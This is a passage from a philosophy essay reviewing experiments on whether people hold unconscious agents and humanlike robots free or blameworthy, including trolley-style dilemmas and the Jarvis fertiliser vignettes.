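People tended to agree that the conscious Sal acted freely and to disagree that the unconscious one did, although the two behaved identically. Shepherd says their answers about moral responsibility followed much the same pattern. This is good evidence that many people accept something like the consciousness requirement. The result is awkward for philosophers who think responsibility depends only on reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and change what one does in response, because the unconscious Sal arguably has as much of that capacity as the conscious one.

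Jim's case is less relevant to the zombie, because Jim is conscious throughout and lacks only awareness of Larry or control of his hand. Even when Jim couldn't consciously see Larry, people tended to think he had punched him freely. But 40 of the 99 people who read that version also said Jim was aware of punching Larry. They seem to have found it hard to believe that anyone could aim a punch so well without being conscious of it. Similarly, 26 of the 94 people who read about the unconscious Sal didn't think it made sense to suppose that he behaved just like a human being, a view close to Dennett's.

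The second experiment also gives a reason to be careful with ratings of blame. When Jim's uncontrollable hand threw the punch, people tended to blame the violent Jim (4.23) but not the peaceful one (3.20). Shepherd suspects that people wanted to blame a thug and that this biased their answers.

In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall followed up the experiment on Sal and got a rather different result. They analysed the answers of 278 students at Georgia State University, who had read about robots that look, talk and act just like humans. Some students read that the robots actually feel pain, see colours and experience emotions, and others that they only appear to. The students credited the conscious robots with more free will, though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). They did not hold the conscious robots significantly more responsible.

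The size of the effect also differed between the two experiments. In Shepherd's, whether Sal was conscious accounted for about a third of the variation in participants' ratings of Sal's free will. In the later experiment, consciousness accounted for only about 1%, as calculated from the published statistics.

One possible reason is that Shepherd told people that the unconscious Sal didn't consciously deliberate. Nahmias and colleagues described their robots as lacking only conscious experiences such as pain, colours and emotions, and the students thought these robots could reason roughly as well as the others. So Shepherd's participants may have been reacting partly to a lack of deliberation, which would help Semler, whose unfeeling agent deliberates well. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Shepherd asked about one machine that had just done something good or bad, whereas the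 students judged a whole class of robots. Students may also not think as other people do.

Nahmias and colleagues also looked at why consciousness affected the students' answers about free will. Students who thought the robots could feel emotions such as guilt and joy attributed more free will to them, but crediting the robots with sensations such as sounds and smells made no further difference. This fits Madva's view, on which responsibility depends on feelings like resentment and guilt, better than the view that any experience is enough. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't vary emotions separately from other experiences. Some students may have rated robots higher on every question.

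Robots may not be good substitutes for zombies. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 324 students read about either robots or humans doing the same things, such as apologising for a spilt drink. The students rated the robots lower on free will, responsibility and even reasoning. If people rate a machine lower because it is a machine, we can't infer from their answers how they would judge a zombie made of flesh.

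People may also decide whether something is free before they decide whether it is conscious. *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* reports that telling people a humanoid's behaviour is determined changes how readily they call it conscious. People may also use "conscious" differently from philosophers. Sytsma and Snater, in *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*, list dictionary definitions that include "aware of what one is doing" and "deliberate; intentional". Anyone who takes "not conscious" to mean "not deliberate" has a reason to excuse Sal that Semler would also accept.

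### Robots that kill one to save several

Sal only steals a wallet, but *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) tested judgements about killing, using a dilemma in which an agent can save several people by sacrificing one. In two online experiments with 316 people, participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from a robot than from a human, and blamed the robot more than the human for not making it. They generally thought a human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but still blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing. In three further studies, Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* again found that people blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action.

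Many people do blame robots for deaths. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports that roughly 60 to 70% of participants across several of Malle's experiments felt comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms. Sparrow was wrong about what most of these participants would say, although a large minority agreed with him.

People don't always seem to want robots to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 people in total, on a choice between rescuing one innocent victim of an accident and rescuing two people who had caused it. People judged a robot more favourably when it rescued the innocent victim. Unlike Malle's dilemma, this one didn't include the option of doing nothing.

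Hristova and Grinberg compared a robot that feels with a system that doesn't. Their 159 participants read about a runaway trolley at a metal plant. The trolley will kill five workers unless somebody presses a button that drops another worker onto the rails. For some participants, a man pressed the button. For others it was a humanoid robot that "perceives, thinks, feels and make decisions like a human", or an automated system that runs on advanced algorithms. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average blame was 3.1 for the man, 2.4 for the feeling robot and 3.0 for the automated system.

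If people thought that only something that can feel could be to blame, the automated system should have had the lowest score. But the differences between pairs of agents weren't statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that participants didn't blame the robot any more for being able to feel. Hristova and Grinberg suggest that participants may also have had the automated system's designers in mind when they blamed it.

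### Guilty states of mind

A murderer needs the right state of mind, so it matters whether people think a machine can have one. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, told 347 Americans about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser despite a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater, which could harm people nearby. The researchers described three versions of the robot:

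- The simplest has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health".
- The second has those concepts too, can use language and can work out what people are thinking.
- The third also develops something like emotions, for example by associating "distress" with a low battery.

People blamed the second and third robots about equally, but they blamed the simplest one much less and were less willing to say it knew about the risk. Kneer and Stuart conclude that a robot has to understand minds before people will blame it, but the second robot had also gained the concepts of pollution and health, which could also explain the difference. Either way, blame depended on what the robot could understand, much as Semler thinks it should. The experiment doesn't show that feelings are irrelevant, because a robot that associates distress with a low battery may not feel distressed.

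People thought it was about equally wrong for each of the three robots to use the fertiliser. Like Semler, they seem to accept that a machine can act wrongly without being much to blame.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, the same two researchers gave 513 people a similar story in which Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot. Jarvis either knew or didn't know that the fertiliser pollutes groundwater, and the neighbours either fell seriously ill or escaped harm because of a rainy season. People's answers depended far more on whether Jarvis knew than on which of the three Jarvis was. They rated the act as about equally wrong for all three. They blamed the company about as much as the human, and blamed the robot somewhat less.

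Participants also seem to have meant it literally when they said that the robot knew. Stuart and Kneer let them choose more cautious wordings, such as that the robot "knew" in scare quotes or merely "had information", but they didn't favour these for the robot any more than for the human.

Scientific American describes research in which people would apply some psychological terms to companies but would not accept sentences such as "Acme Corporation is now experiencing great joy". If people blame a company as much as a person but don't think it feels anything, their ordinary idea of blame may not require its target to have feelings of its own. Bernáth could reply that people who blame a company are thinking of those who work there.

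Stuart and Kneer also found that people blamed the robot less when the neighbours fell ill than when they escaped harm. They suggest that once someone is hurt, people want to find a human who can answer for it. This is plausible, but other results don't fit this pattern. In the experiment with 347 people, whether anyone fell ill made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the robot. Stuart and Kneer also mention research on car accidents in which people blamed artificial drivers more than human ones, and the difference grew as the harm got worse. So it isn't clear whether a death makes people blame a machine more or less.

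Someone can blame a machine for a decision and also think that it should never have made one. Bigman and Gray report nine studies of attitudes to machines that make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. People disliked machines making these decisions, partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind. This fits the common feeling behind the dignity objection, but doesn't show whether people minded the lack of thought or the lack of feeling.

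### Looking for a victim

The psychologist Kurt Gray, who worked on the study of the thirteen characters, has developed these ideas into a general theory of moral judgement. On this theory, to see something as wrong is to see an agent harming a patient who can suffer, so people who notice either the agent or the patient tend to look for the other.

Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward tested part of the theory in five experiments published in 2014. They used acts that many people find disgusting or sacrilegious but that don't seem to hurt anyone. People tended to see victims even in these cases, including when they had little time to think. The researchers concluded that people perceive harm automatically when they judge something to be wrong, rather than inventing a victim afterwards to justify themselves.

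In 2022, Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow raised a problem for the theory, which they called the puzzle of wrongless harms. People don't condemn every act in which one person knowingly harms another. Few would condemn a baker whose better shop ruins his rival, for example, even if he knew it would. So to judge an act wrong, people must think not only that an agent harmed a victim but also that he broke a rule or did something he had no right to do.

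This criticism is compatible with the narrower claim that people who see a wrong expect to find a victim, and people who see a victim look for someone to blame. If people do have this tendency, it could explain why the death of the woman under the boulder can feel like an injustice and not just a disaster. But the feeling would then be poor evidence that anyone wronged her, because people would tend to have it whether or not there was a wrongdoer.

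### From what people think to what is true

As with "kill", how people use the word "blame" is better evidence about what the word means than about who deserves blame. If most people are willing to say that a robot is to blame, a philosopher can't claim that the word obviously excludes robots, but the robot may still not deserve blame.

People's judgements about minds also change for reasons that have nothing to do with minds. In one experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), three groups of about 170 people each rated how well humanlike robots could understand harm. The average rating was 40 when the robots did hazardous work, 47 in the control group, and 49 in a third group, which read about robots that died but not from hazardous work. Ratings of moral concern differed more, at 35, 51 and 49 respectively. Hazardous work doesn't make a robot worse at understanding harm. A likelier explanation,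 which the paper gives, is that people feel uneasy about using robots this way and feel better if they think less of the robots' minds.

Shepherd accepts that ordinary opinion doesn't decide which theory of responsibility is true, but he thinks a philosopher who rejects ordinary opinion should explain why, which seems fair. Stuart and Kneer offer such an explanation for robots. They suggest that people slip into blaming a robot by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, a convenient way to predict what it will do.

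If people's reluctance to hold the unconscious Sal responsible counts for the consciousness requirement, their willingness to blame Jarvis should count against it, unless there is a separate reason to think they are wrong about Jarvis. Defenders of the requirement could reply that Shepherd told people that Sal felt nothing, whereas nobody told them whether Jarvis felt anything. Some may have assumed that a robot that knows about a risk is conscious.

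A better test would describe two killers who plan, understand and deliberate equally well and differ only in whether they feel anything. None of these experiments quite does that. But even if everyone acquitted the zombie, Semler could still argue that they were all mistaken. A survey in Savigny in 1457 might have found strong support for hanging the sow, which would have shown something about how the villagers understood punishment but not whether the sow deserved it.
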